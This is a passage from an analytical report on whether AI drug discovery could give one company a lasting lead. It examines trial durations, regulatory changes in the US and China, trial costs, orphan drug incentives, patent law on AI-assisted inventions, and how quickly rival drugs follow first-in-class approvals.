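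These cases can't establish a success rate either. Journalists and investors notice drugs that do unusually well or fail after heavy publicity, so the famous cases are unrepresentative. Even approval of rentosertib would be only modest evidence that AI helps. Suppose AI either doubles a drug's chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval, from BIO's average of 7.9% to 15.8%, or makes no difference. One approval would be twice as likely in the first case, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely should become about 67% confident that AI helps.

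Only repeated successes by one company would be evidence of a lasting lead. Zasocitinib, rentosertib and GB-0895 came from three different discoverers, one of which has already sold its drug. If Insilico followed rentosertib with two or three more first-in-class drugs against targets its AI had chosen, while rivals with similar models kept failing, luck would be a much less plausible explanation. Insilico's most advanced drug is not due to finish Phase 3 until late 2029.

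## Trial times, trial costs and drug regulation

A drug takes about ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, at least five times as long as any lead in drug-design AI has lasted so far. Rivals' trials are slow too, so a company that starts a year earlier should, on average, finish a year earlier. But companies differ in how fast they run trials, and one with slightly worse AI can overtake the leader by recruiting patients sooner. The wait also delays the profits that would pay for better models.

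### Where the ten years go

The time from Phase 1 to approval fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive. The 2025 figure equals the 2022 peak, and the article describes it as the longest of the past decade.

IQVIA's figures allow a rough breakdown. Enrolment in a typical trial took 16.3 months in 2025, so three trials in a row would need about 49 months for enrolment. The gaps between trials totalled 17 months in 2024, according to Business Wire, and grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, puts a normal FDA review at 10 to 12 months. That leaves about 40 months for everything else.

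| Part of development | Approximate months | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling patients in three trials | 49 | Finding eligible people who agree to take part |
| Treatment, follow-up, set-up and analysis | 40 | How slowly the disease and the drug's effects develop |
| Gaps between trials | 20 | Company decisions, funding and preparation |
| FDA review | 11 | The regulator |

These numbers are only a guide, because the typical times for each part don't necessarily add up to the typical total, and Phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers finish enrolling faster than most.

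Development time rose by about 13 months between 2024 and 2025, to ten years. Longer gaps explain three of those months, and slower enrolment perhaps four more. Enrolment slowed partly because the mix of drugs changed. The IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials enrolled faster than the year before, but they still take longer to enrol than other trials, and they made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling. The rise is therefore weak evidence that any particular kind of trial has become slower.

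### Biology, patients and managers

Insilico's Phase 3 trial of rentosertib shows how much of the delay comes from recruitment. The main results are due 37 months after the first patient started treatment. Each patient takes part for a year, so the last of about 320 must join within 25 months. To meet that deadline, each of the 47 centres has to recruit one patient every three to four months. With twice as many equally productive centres, Insilico could finish about a year sooner, but spending more would not shorten the year of treatment.

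By Amodei's rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. Eighty patients could join in about six months, and the trial would take a year and a half instead of three years. If an AI found such drugs, they would also reach the market sooner.

But regulators also want to know about rare harms, and a large benefit does not make those easier to detect. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, its developer must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. In a group of 80 people, it would see no cases 92% of the time.

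Applied Clinical Trials attributes the gaps between trials to late decisions and poor preparation, and biology has little to do with them. A rich company can shorten a gap by preparing for Phase 3 before it knows the Phase 2 results. At the average Phase 2 success rate of 35.9%, it would waste this preparation nearly two times in three. A small company that needs good Phase 2 results to raise its next round of funding usually can't take that risk. A company that eliminated the gaps would gain about 20 months on an average rival, almost as much as the longest lead in drug-design AI so far.

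### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI makes ideas easier to generate while testing stays slow, untested ideas should pile up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists and found some evidence of this. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall adds that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments.

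The survey covers science in general, so it offers little direct evidence about clinical trials. Its respondents came from online panels, which may attract unusually keen AI users. Google, which sells AI, led the study. AI may have sped up testing for the 25% whose backlog shrank, or helped them discard bad ideas without testing them.

Checking AI's output takes time too. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Codreanu told Hall that checking differs a lot between fields. Formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, but a laboratory has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, said that automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Google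 DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

There is no sign yet of a surge in new drug candidates. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that the data company Citeline counted 22,940 in development at the start of 2026, 3.92% fewer than a year earlier and the first fall since the mid-1990s. Citeline cautioned about an internal adjustment, so the fall may be partly artificial, but a large surge would probably still have shown up.

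### What regulators have changed

Regulators in the US and China have recently changed several rules. Most of the changes shorten the beginning or end of drug development, but not the long middle.

| Change | Stage affected | Likely saving | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI in submissions | Evidence from trials and manufacturing | None directly | Still a draft in May |
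| Less manufacturing data before first trial | Before Phase 1 | 6 to 12 months for companies that used to submit too much | In use since June |
| Help from research institutions with first trial | Before Phase 1 | Not yet known | Pilot began in September |
| Fewer animal tests | Mostly before Phase 1 | Varies by drug | Starting with antibodies |
| Faster trial clearance in China | Before a trial starts | About six weeks | In use since September 2025 |
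| One main trial instead of two | Phase 3 | Many patients and much money, but often little time | FDA default since February; detailed guidance in draft |
| Priority vouchers | FDA review | Eight months or more for several drugs | Reportedly shelved, which the government disputes |

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI covers models used to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. For example, a company that used a model to predict which patients need closer monitoring for a side effect would have to define the model's role and show that the model was reliable enough for that role. The guidance excludes drug discovery. An AI-designed molecule therefore needs the same trials as any other, and its owner gets no special route to approval.

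The largest estimated saving before Phase 1 comes from submitting less manufacturing data. Some companies had been submitting far more than a first human trial requires, so the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) sets out what they need. Large companies with experienced regulatory staff probably made this mistake less often, so the advice should help small companies most. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to start human testing sooner, and this program should also help small companies most.

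Animal testing could matter more for an AI lead. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022, and the FDA now encourages cell-based tests and computer models as replacements. The immediate time savings may be small, because companies run many of the longer animal studies alongside early human trials. But if the FDA accepted one company's private AI model in place of an animal study, that company would gain speed that its rivals could not match unless they showed their own models were equally reliable.

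#### One trial or two

The FDA traditionally expected two successful "pivotal" trials, the large studies on which approval mainly depends. In February 2026 it made one trial plus supporting evidence the default, as Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* explains. Congress had allowed this since 1997, and many companies already relied on it. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026), Stanford's Robert Kaplan found that from 2017 on, approvals were most often based on one study.

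Dropping a trial cuts costs more than it cuts time. For example, if Generate Biomedicines runs its two Phase 3 asthma trials at the same time, needing only one would halve the number of patients but would not produce results sooner unless the remaining trial could recruit from both sets of hospitals.

The change also makes approval depend more on luck. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of beating placebo in one trial, but only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. The supporting evidence is meant to compensate for this. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the results are "exceptionally compelling". In September 2026 their leaders argued against a fixed one-trial default. A company that wants to sell worldwide may therefore still run two trials.

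#### Faster reviews for chosen drugs

The FDA's most dramatic change was to introduce priority vouchers. Martin Makary, then its commissioner, announced in June 2025 that drugs matching national priorities would get a decision in one to two months. McGovern reports that 22 drugs received vouchers and 12 have won approval, several of them at least eight months early. Most frontier AI models lead their rivals by less than eight months, so a government decision about one drug could outweigh the advantage of having the best AI model.

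Established companies such as Eli Lilly, Merck and Novo Nordisk won some of these approvals, and critics suspected favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands, including for lower prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the voucher programme, but the US health department says the programme continues.

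These policies could change again soon. On 1 December Sara Brenner again became the FDA's acting commissioner, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*. A start-up with one drug and a year's cash may not survive a review that takes longer than planned, while a large company with many drugs can cope with a few such delays.

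#### China

China's regulator now aims to clear trials of qualifying innovative drugs in 30 working days, down from 60. The six weeks saved are only about 1% of a ten-year development process, so faster clearance is a small part of China's appeal to drug developers. *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the US is still losing ground to China in clinical trials. According to IQVIA, China leads in Phase 1 trials and the US in Phases 2 and 3.

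Sources differ on whether the number of clinical trials in China is rising. Xinhua's *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026) cites the regulator's figure of more than 2,900 new-drug trials registered in 2025, an 18% rise. The IQVIA Institute found that companies based in China started fewer trials that year. Both could be right, because foreign companies and hospitals also run trials there. New drugs can also now reach Chinese patients first. In July 2026, *‘Historic breakthrough’: China approves novel drug ahead of US, Japan and Europe* (Zhang, 2026) reported one such approval. Faster trials in China help any company that can run them, whether or not it has the best AI.

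### Who can pay for the slow stages

High fixed costs normally favour large companies. Santoro says a Phase 3 trial costs $20 million and often far more, and Sertkaya and colleagues put the average for the phase at $89.3 million. A company with many products can survive several failures on that scale.

Yet small companies start most trials. IQVIA reports that emerging drug companies accounted for 68% of trial starts in 2025, up from 56% in 2019. These companies can hire contract companies to run their trials, and the FDA publishes the same rules for everyone.

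The 68% figure overstates small companies' strength, because a Phase 1 trial with 30 people counts as much as a Phase 3 trial with 3,000. Emerging companies lead most Phase 1 trials, while large ones are more prominent in Phase 3, where money and regulatory experience matter more. Trial costs therefore protect incumbents. But many large drug companies compete to buy or license the best drugs from small ones.

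The one-trial default makes Phase 3 cheaper but a mishap more damaging. Clinical Supply Leader gives an example in which each pivotal trial has a 4% chance of being ruined by a supply or conduct problem, such as medicine stored at the wrong temperature. The chance of ending up with no usable trial is then 4% with one trial, compared with 0.16% with two independent trials. The 4% is an assumption, but the same reasoning applies to any small risk. A large company could repeat a ruined trial, while a small one might run out of money.

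A company rich enough to try to dominate the industry would also need a lot of volunteers. By the first section's estimate, 20 approvals a year would require about 160 drug candidates entering Phase 1. With average success rates and one trial of average size per phase, testing them would take about 52,000 volunteers a year. A global company could recruit that many, but the volunteers must have the right diseases, and rivals would be recruiting many of the same people for their own trials.

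### Cheap candidates and rare diseases

Patients are scarcest in rare diseases, where a first mover could be hard to displace. Suppose a disease has 5,000 patients and one in ten is eligible and willing to join a trial. Two average Phase 2 trials would enrol almost all of those 500 people. A company that started first could leave its rivals with almost nobody to enrol for years.

Under the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, companies developing drugs for rare diseases can get a tax credit for clinical testing, waived fees and seven years of exclusivity. During those years the FDA will not normally approve the same drug from another company for the same disease. The period starts only at approval, so slow trials do not use up any of it.

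Santoro warns that AI could make these incentives easier to exploit. Companies have sometimes divided a common disease into rare subgroups, won exclusivity for one of them and ended up with a very profitable drug. A company can apply for orphan status for many more candidates if they are cheap. The Act also lets a company qualify by showing that it does not expect to recover its costs. Santoro thinks this test needs re-examining because Congress wrote it when discovery was far more expensive.

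However, orphan status alone does not keep rivals off the market, because exclusivity begins only after approval. A company still has to pay for trials, and Santoro accepts that cheaper discovery changes little at that stage. Rivals can also seek approval for a different molecule for the same disease. The Act could help a company with very many candidates gain a series of small monopolies, but each would need its own successful trial. In October 2026 the FDA announced a new framework for reviewing rare-disease drugs. One analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) said it might make approvals less of a "guessing game" for investors. More predictable approvals would make this strategy easier to finance for start-ups as well as large companies.

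### Using AI to run trials

AI might also speed up the trials themselves. Companies already use it to choose hospitals, find eligible patients in medical records and process data. Applied Clinical Trials argues that AI may be most valuable for coordinating whole programmes and closing the gaps between trials. The article gives no measurements, and IQVIA sells such services.

Industry-wide data show no improvement in trial times so far. Between 2024 and 2025, median enrolment time rose by 1.4 months and the gaps between trials grew by three months. Roland sees an effect of AI on success rates but not on overall speed. Khairil and colleagues estimate that AI shortens the early search for targets and molecules by about 30 to 70%, but find little reduction in late-stage costs or regulatory timelines. AI could still be helping in some trials, since gains at a minority of companies would barely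 change an industry median.

The FDA uses AI as well. Its language model, Elsa, helps staff summarise and write reports, and in December 2025 the agency announced plans to use AI agents in reviews. The number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*), though that does not measure time saved. The departures of Makary and two senior technology officials have left the plans uncertain. If Elsa speeds up reviews, every applicant should benefit.

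If AI halved enrolment time, eliminated the gaps between trials and cut FDA review to two months, it would save about 24, 20 and 9 months respectively, based on the rough breakdown above. A drug would then take about five and a half years instead of ten, and most of that time would be treatment and follow-up.

A single company could keep only the first two time savings to itself, but together they come to about 44 months. That is longer than any lead in drug-design AI so far, so exclusive AI for running trials could be worth more to its owner than a better model for designing molecules. Keeping it exclusive would be hard, because hospitals hold the patient records it needs and work with many drug companies, and contract companies such as IQVIA have a strong incentive to sell faster trials to all their customers.

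## Patent law and inventions made with AI

A patent gives a drug's owner firm control over one molecule and its close relatives, but usually not over the biological target the drug acts on. A company with better AI can therefore protect each good molecule it finds, but its rivals can still look for different molecules with the same effect. AI could change how much control patents give, because patent protection depends on what a human inventor did and on what an ordinary researcher could have done.

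### What a drug patent covers

A company can patent a molecule, its use against a disease, its formulation (such as a slow-release tablet) or the process for making it. The patent on the molecule is the most valuable because it covers every use of the molecule, no matter how it is made. Rivals can often avoid the other kinds by choosing a different coating or manufacturing route. But each later patent has its own 20-year term, so a large collection can delay copies after the patent on the molecule expires, as AbbVie's did for the arthritis drug Humira.

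Patents on small molecules usually claim a core structure plus a list of possible chemical groups for each open position, which lawyers call a Markush claim. A core with four open positions and 30 options for each covers 810,000 molecules, of which the owner may have made only a few dozen. Insilico has two US patents on rentosertib, according to the law firm Steptoe. One claims a group of compounds that includes the drug, and the other claims the use of a similar group to block an enzyme.

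To be patented, an invention must pass three main tests. It must be new, so nobody can have published it earlier. It must be non-obvious, meaning a typical specialist would not have reached it by ordinary effort (Europe and China call this an inventive step). And the application must teach such a specialist how to make and use the invention, which US lawyers call enablement. The applicant does not have to prove that the drug works in patients, or even in animals.

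### Twenty years from filing

A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and a company can file only once it has a molecule to describe. If AI cuts the search for that molecule from five years to one, the company can start selling the drug sooner, but its period of patent-protected sales is no longer than before.

The filing date matters more. Ni (2026) says in *The Struggling Hypothetical* that companies usually file before animal testing begins. According to IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025), large companies prefer to wait until just before human trials, because each year they delay filing makes the patent expire a year later. Small biotechs file earlier, with less data, because they need patents to show investors.

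Governments extend drug patents to make up for some of the time lost in trials. Under the US Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a patent owner can extend one patent per drug by half the time spent in trials plus all the time spent in FDA review, counting only time after the patent was granted. The extension can't exceed five years, and the extended patent can't last more than 14 years after the drug's approval. Europe also allows up to five years, with a limit of 15 years after approval, and China has had the same limits as the US since 2021.

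The table shows the result in the US if trials and review take ten years, as they do now, and if they take five and a half years, as they might with very good AI. It assumes that laboratory and animal work takes 31 months and that the patent office takes two years to grant the patent.

| When the owner files | Trials and review | Patent left at approval | Extension | Protected sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
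| Start of Phase 1 | 10 years | 10.0 years | 4.0 years | 14.0 years |
| Start of Phase 1 | 5.5 years | 14.5 years | none | 14.5 years |
| Start of laboratory and animal work | 10 years | 7.4 years | 5.0 years | 12.4 years |
| Start of laboratory and animal work | 5.5 years | 11.9 years | 2.1 years | 14.0 years |

Faster trials lengthen the protected period by only about six months for the late filer and 19 months for the early one, because the extension already makes up for much of the delay. The first row would still be 14 years with the 8.3-year median for clinical development that OpenAI cites. The larger benefit is earning the profits sooner. At the 11% annual cost of capital that Sertkaya and colleagues use, the same profits are worth about 60% more if they arrive four and a half years earlier.

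The extension would stop mattering if development became faster still. A drug approved two years after filing would have 18 years of protected sales, during which its owner's AI could be superseded many times. If Amodei is right about how fast medicine could advance, patents would become a much better way to turn a short lead in AI into a long lead in the drug market.

Competition pushes companies to file early, because the US, Europe and China all award a patent to the first company to file. A company that expects rivals to find the same molecule can't safely wait for Phase 1. If trials take ten years, filing at the start of laboratory work shortens its protection by about 19 months.

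### Who invented a molecule that AI designed

*International perspectives on AI-driven pharmaceutical IP challenges* recounts how Stephen Thaler filed two US patent applications in 2019 naming an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused them. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, confirmed that an inventor must be human. It left open what happens when a human invents something with AI's help, which is the normal case in drug discovery.

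The USPTO has twice issued guidance on who counts as an inventor when AI is used. Its February 2024 guidance borrowed the test for human co-inventors, under which each person must contribute significantly to the invention. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew the earlier guidance in November 2025. Examiners now treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and ask whether a person had "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". They apply the co-inventor test only when more than one person is involved. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions, and that the new one mainly encourages examiners to grant more patents.

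The new test is easier to satisfy in practice, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, but it could be harder as written. A chemist working alone with AI must have had the complete idea, whereas in 2024 a significant contribution was enough. The guidance also does not bind the courts, and a competitor can challenge a patent years after its grant.

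Rentosertib would make a good test case. Its developers say that one Insilico system ranked the target first among the kinases it evaluated, and another ran 30 generative models in parallel to design molecules. People chose which pocket on the protein to aim at, set limits on the designs, and picked which ones to make and test. The patents name only people as inventors. Steptoe explains how a challenger might argue that the AI conceived the molecule, but takes no view on whether naming only people is a problem.

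If a court agreed, Insilico might have no remedy. Owners can normally correct a wrong list of inventors, but they can't add an AI to it. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, decided in April 2026, the Federal Circuit held that a patent is invalid if its list of inventors is wrong and the owner can't correct it. Steptoe notes that courts have not yet decided how much people must contribute to conceiving a molecule.

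The risk is higher for antibodies than for small molecules, according to Fenwick's *Some AI-Discovered Drugs Carry More IP Risks Than Others*. Once an AI has written out an antibody's sequence, a laboratory can make it by routine methods, which leaves little for a person to invent. By contrast, a chemist often has to work out how to make a new small molecule. However, US law keeps biosimilars off the market for 12 years after a biological drug's approval, with or without a patent, compared with five years for generics of a new chemical drug. An antibody's owner would therefore lose less without a patent than it seems, although rivals could sell the same antibody if they ran their own full trials.

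This slightly weakens the winner-takes-all claim, because the company whose AI works most independently has the weakest case for a patent. Companies can address this by having people make real choices and recording them, as Insilico says it does. Sterne Kessler, another law firm, wants Congress to let owners file without naming any inventor. It expects more invalid patents and more secrecy if Congress doesn't.

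Europe and China also require human inventors. But the European Patent Office does not check whether the people named invented anything, and a mistake in naming them mostly matters if someone else claims to own the invention. A patent that failed in the US for this reason could therefore survive in Europe.

### Claiming a whole class

A company that could patent every molecule acting on a target would own a drug class, which would be a big step towards durable dominance. The Congressional Research Service's *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) describes how Amgen tried this with antibodies against PCSK9, a protein that hinders the removal of LDL cholesterol from the blood. In 2011 Amgen and Sanofi each patented their own antibody by its exact sequence. Amgen also obtained patents on all antibodies, potentially millions, that bind one region of PCSK9 and block its action. It then sued Sanofi for infringing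 these broader patents.

Amgen's patents listed 26 antibodies by sequence and gave two methods for finding the rest of the antibodies it claimed. One was to generate many antibodies and test them, and the other was to swap some amino acids in a known antibody and test the result. The Supreme Court unanimously called these methods "two research assignments" and held the broad claims invalid. Nobody could tell in advance which antibodies would work, so Amgen had not taught others how to make all the ones it claimed.

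The decision did not ban broad claims, but companies have used it to challenge other patents and have started to narrow their own. Courts have also continued to strike down claims in patents that disclose too little. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld the invalidation of two patents on methods of treating cancer held by Wyeth, a Pfizer company (McDermott (2026), *CAFC Affirms Lack of Enablement Ruling Due to Gaps in Specification*). A jury had found that AstraZeneca infringed the patents, and the ruling ended Pfizer's hopes of reviving a $107.5 million verdict, as Law360's *Fed. Circ. Affirms AstraZeneca Win Over $107.5M Verdict* reports. The standard for antibodies is still in dispute and is among the issues covered in Law360's *4 Patent Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026*.

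Europe has been less consistent. The European Patent Office struck out some of Amgen's broad PCSK9 claims in 2020, but in November 2025 the appeal court of the Unified Patent Court, which covers 18 EU countries, upheld another Amgen patent. That patent covers the use of antibodies that block PCSK9 to treat high cholesterol, and defines those antibodies by what they do. Chinese examiners usually ask for the sequences of the parts that bind. A first mover may therefore control more of a drug class in much of Europe than in the US or China.

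AI might help patent owners regain some breadth. pharmaphorum's *Patentability and predictability in AI-assisted drug discovery* argues that better prediction could strengthen patents in a field that courts treat as unpredictable. If a model could reliably predict which of a million antibodies would work, making the ones that work would no longer take much trial and error. Current models are far from this. About 16% of Chai-2's designs bound their targets, so a laboratory would still have to test every design to find the ones that bind.

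A private model creates a further difficulty, because the application has to teach an ordinary specialist who does not have the model how to make and use the invention. The company would probably have to disclose the model or rely on one that everyone can use. Either choice could let it claim more molecules, but it would lose some of its lead over competitors.

### Whether routine AI makes molecules obvious

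Better prediction also hurts patent owners, because a molecule looks more obvious if any competent chemist's software would suggest it. To prove obviousness under current US law, a challenger normally has to show why a chemist would have started from a particular known compound and changed it in the right way. That is hard when small changes have unpredictable effects, and much easier if a standard program recommends the change.

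In *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), the Federal Circuit accepted that the ordinary specialist can have access to machine learning. The case was about heart monitors, but Ni thinks it adds to the uncertainty for drugs. Courts would have to decide which model the specialist uses, on what data, and how skilfully. DeCosta and Onochie found in *Navigating the Future* (2025) that, as of June 2025, the USPTO had issued no guidance on how AI affects novelty, obviousness or enablement.

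Ni reviews the idea of testing whether a claimed molecule was obvious by seeing if AI can generate it again. Suppose a challenger gives a 2025 model the target and asks for 1,000 designs, and the patented molecule is among them. This is weaker evidence that the molecule was obvious in 2025 than it looks, because the challenger already knows the answer and might have tried hundreds of settings before finding one that produced it. The same model may also give different designs each time.

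Ni groups the proposed reforms by whether they keep, adapt or replace the current test for non-obviousness. One adaptation would compare an invention with what a person using the best available model could do. Ni prefers to replace the test with one of "inventive commercial viability", under which the FDA would advise on the technical merits and the USPTO would decide. Until that happens, Ni suggests that applicants rely on new targets or unexpected properties.

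A higher bar for patentability would hurt some companies more than others. If courts assume that ordinary specialists use ordinary AI, molecules that any company could design would become unpatentable, but the leader could still patent those that only its private model could find. If courts instead used the best model anywhere as the standard, the leader's discoveries would be the first to look obvious. The first rule seems more likely, because obviousness has always depended on what ordinary specialists know and do. The advantage it would give the leader may be the best legal argument for the winner-takes-all claim, though it would last only while the leader's model stays ahead.

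### Molecules published in bulk

Anyone with a generative model can publish millions of structures, and a molecule that is already public is no longer new. Google DeepMind has predicted the structures of more than 300 million proteins, according to *The recognition pathway*, so AI can produce structures at this scale. The USPTO asked for public comments in 2024 on whether AI-generated material should count against later patents. No court appears to have decided the question for drugs.

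Under existing US law, an earlier publication can block a patent on a molecule without any evidence that the molecule works, but only if it enables a specialist to make the molecule. A bare list of a billion structures might fail that test, though this will become less likely as software for planning chemical syntheses improves.

Bulk publication can't cover much of chemistry, since chemists often put the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10<sup>60</sup>. But it could easily cover the close variants of one drug, and somebody could list all 810,000 in the example above in an afternoon. Companies already have to check whether their molecules have been disclosed or claimed before. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* warns that a molecule missing from a model's training data may still appear in an earlier patent or fall within a broad Markush claim, and that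 finding no match in a patent database does not make it legally safe to sell.

An owner could use bulk publication against its rivals. If it published every close relative of its drug, nobody could patent those molecules, and few companies would pay for trials of a drug they couldn't fully protect. IPKat notes that a company that only wants to block others could publish its compounds instead of paying for a patent. But rivals could also learn from the publication which molecules to avoid. Publishing could also prevent the owner from patenting the molecules itself, especially in Europe and China, which allow almost no delay between publishing and filing. The US allows inventors a year.

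### More claims for owners, more routes for rivals

Cheaper drafting with AI should increase the number of patents on each drug. In-house lawyers from Google and Meta said in October 2026 that experienced attorneys in blind tests often preferred AI-written applications to human ones (Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*). A company could have AI suggest doses, combinations, crystal forms and backup molecules, and apply for patents on all of them. But rivals can buy the same drafting tools and use AI to search old papers for grounds to invalidate those patents.

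The best measurements come from the law professors Janet Freilich and Arti Rai. In a 2025 study in *Science*, they matched 77 drug patents from AI companies with 77 similar patents from other companies. IPKat reports these results:

| Share of patents that include | AI companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any animal experiment | 23% | 47% |
| Tests of how the body handles the drug, or of toxicity | 12% | 26% |
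| A specific formulation | 1% | 14% |

Freilich and Rai worry that AI companies are claiming untested molecules too early, which could discourage others from developing them. IPKat replies that companies have little reason to pay for patents on molecules they don't expect to sell, and that leaving out data can be good strategy because an undisclosed dose or formulation can support a separate patent later. Patents from AI companies and other companies contained about the same number of compounds, so AI companies do not seem to have claimed more variants at that time. The applications predate widespread AI drafting, and some of the other companies may have used AI without saying so.

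In a second project, *Using Patents to Assess the Novelty of AI-Generated Drugs*, Freilich and Rai compare the molecules themselves. Their preliminary finding is that the average AI-generated drug is no more novel than other drugs. If that holds, AI companies are mostly working in familiar areas of chemistry, where rivals also have the most data. Even then, one company could have unusually original molecules.

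Followers may gain more from AI than patent owners do. In *AI and Drug Patents*, Quinn (2026) describes "super-fast followers", competitors that analyse a published invention and quickly pursue related molecules. A patent application normally becomes public 18 months after filing. If a rival started then and took 18 months to develop its own candidate, the time Insilico took with rentosertib, it would have one three years after the leader filed. If AI reduced the design work to three months, the gap would shrink to 21 months. In *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, Quinn (2026) warns that AI could weaken the economic basis of drug discovery.

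Some rivals don't wait for publication. Dean Farmer, a patent lawyer, told Fierce Biotech that an investment fund he once worked for filed early patents based on competitors' conference abstracts, trial listings, hiring and other signals, before it knew their chemistry. In 2019 a Stanford researcher published evidence that a protein called CD24 was a promising cancer target. Antengene, a Shanghai company, began human trials of an antibody against it in 2023, two years before the start-up founded on the Stanford work did. AI played no reported part, but the case shows how little protection the discoverer of a target may have.

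Owners can defend themselves by patenting related ideas. Farmer sometimes advises clients to file a cheap patent application on a project they plan to drop, to mislead anyone watching. AI would make these decoys cheaper, but might also make them easier to spot.

A company with a short lead in AI could also try to patent good molecules for hundreds of targets before its rivals caught up. Suppose it filed patent applications for 300 drugs, each for a different target, in one year and could start trials of 30 a year. The first 30 drugs would have about 14 years of protected sales in the US. The last 30 would enter trials nine years after filing and be approved ten years later, with one year left on their patents and an extension of at most five years. Meanwhile, rivals would have learned from the published applications which 300 targets the company's AI had picked.

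A very rich company could start all 300 at once. At Sertkaya and colleagues' average costs and success rates, the trials would cost about $12 billion and produce about 37 approved drugs. That would be extraordinary, but it is less than half of the 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025, so the company would have to repeat it nearly every year to dominate the industry. Doubling its success rate would make the plan much more effective, unless rivals designed better molecules for the same targets.

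### What companies keep secret

Insilico's president, Alex Aliper, says in *AI for drug discovery is booming, but who owns the patents?* that "everybody patents molecules." Companies disagree about whether to patent the AI that finds those molecules. A patent on an algorithm reassures investors, but it discloses to competitors how the algorithm works, and the method may be out of date before the USPTO grants the patent. Infringement is also hard to detect, because a rival would run the algorithm on its own computers. Insilico patents some of its AI methods as well as its molecules, according to IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025).

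Most models and data remain trade secrets. A company can patent a molecule without revealing how it found it, and according to IPKat, even companies devoted to AI usually leave this out. A company can therefore have a monopoly on a drug while keeping secret its method for finding the next one. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no expiry date, so an archive of failed compounds could stay valuable for decades.

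The law protects such secrets against theft and broken promises, but not against a competitor who works out the same thing independently. A rival that trains an equally good model on its own data owes the first company nothing, and several teams matched AlphaFold 3 on standard tests within about a year.

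## Sales records: rival brands, generics and biosimilars

A successful small-molecule drug usually sells in the US for 13 or 14 years before the first generic copy appears. But in recent drug classes, the first rival brand with the same mechanism has typically arrived two or three years after the original drug. So a company that used better AI to launch first would probably have the market to itself for only a small part of its patents' life.

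### How soon rivals arrive

*Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) examined when companies developed and patented the drugs that entered new classes over five decades. The dates fit a race, in which several companies work on the same mechanism at once and one finishes first, better than the pattern critics of follow-on drugs often assume, in which companies wait for a first-in-class drug to succeed and then imitate it. The US drug industry's trade association partly funded the project, and the industry benefits if people stop seeing follow-on drugs as copies, but later data support the finding.

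Those data come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, where DiMasi worked. The center examined 40 drug classes whose first drug won US approval between 1998 and 2011. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports that, in the classes that began in 2005 or later, 90% of the follow-on drugs had already entered Phase 1 when the first drug was approved, and 57% had entered Phase 3. The first drug approved had often started development later than its rivals.

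The gap between the first and second drugs in a class seems to have shrunk. Applied Clinical Trials gives a median of 4.7 years for classes that began from 1998 to 2004, and 2.3 years for those that began from 2005 to 2011. An earlier Tufts study, summarised in Applied Clinical Trials' *Me-Too's Struggle* (2010), put the average at nine years in the 1960s.

Part of this decline may be an artefact. Tufts included only classes that had at least two drugs, and its counts seem to end in 2014. A first drug approved in 2011 could therefore enter the sample only if a rival arrived within about three years, while one approved in 1998 could enter if a rival arrived within 16. Recent gaps would look shorter than old ones even if rivals were arriving no faster than before.

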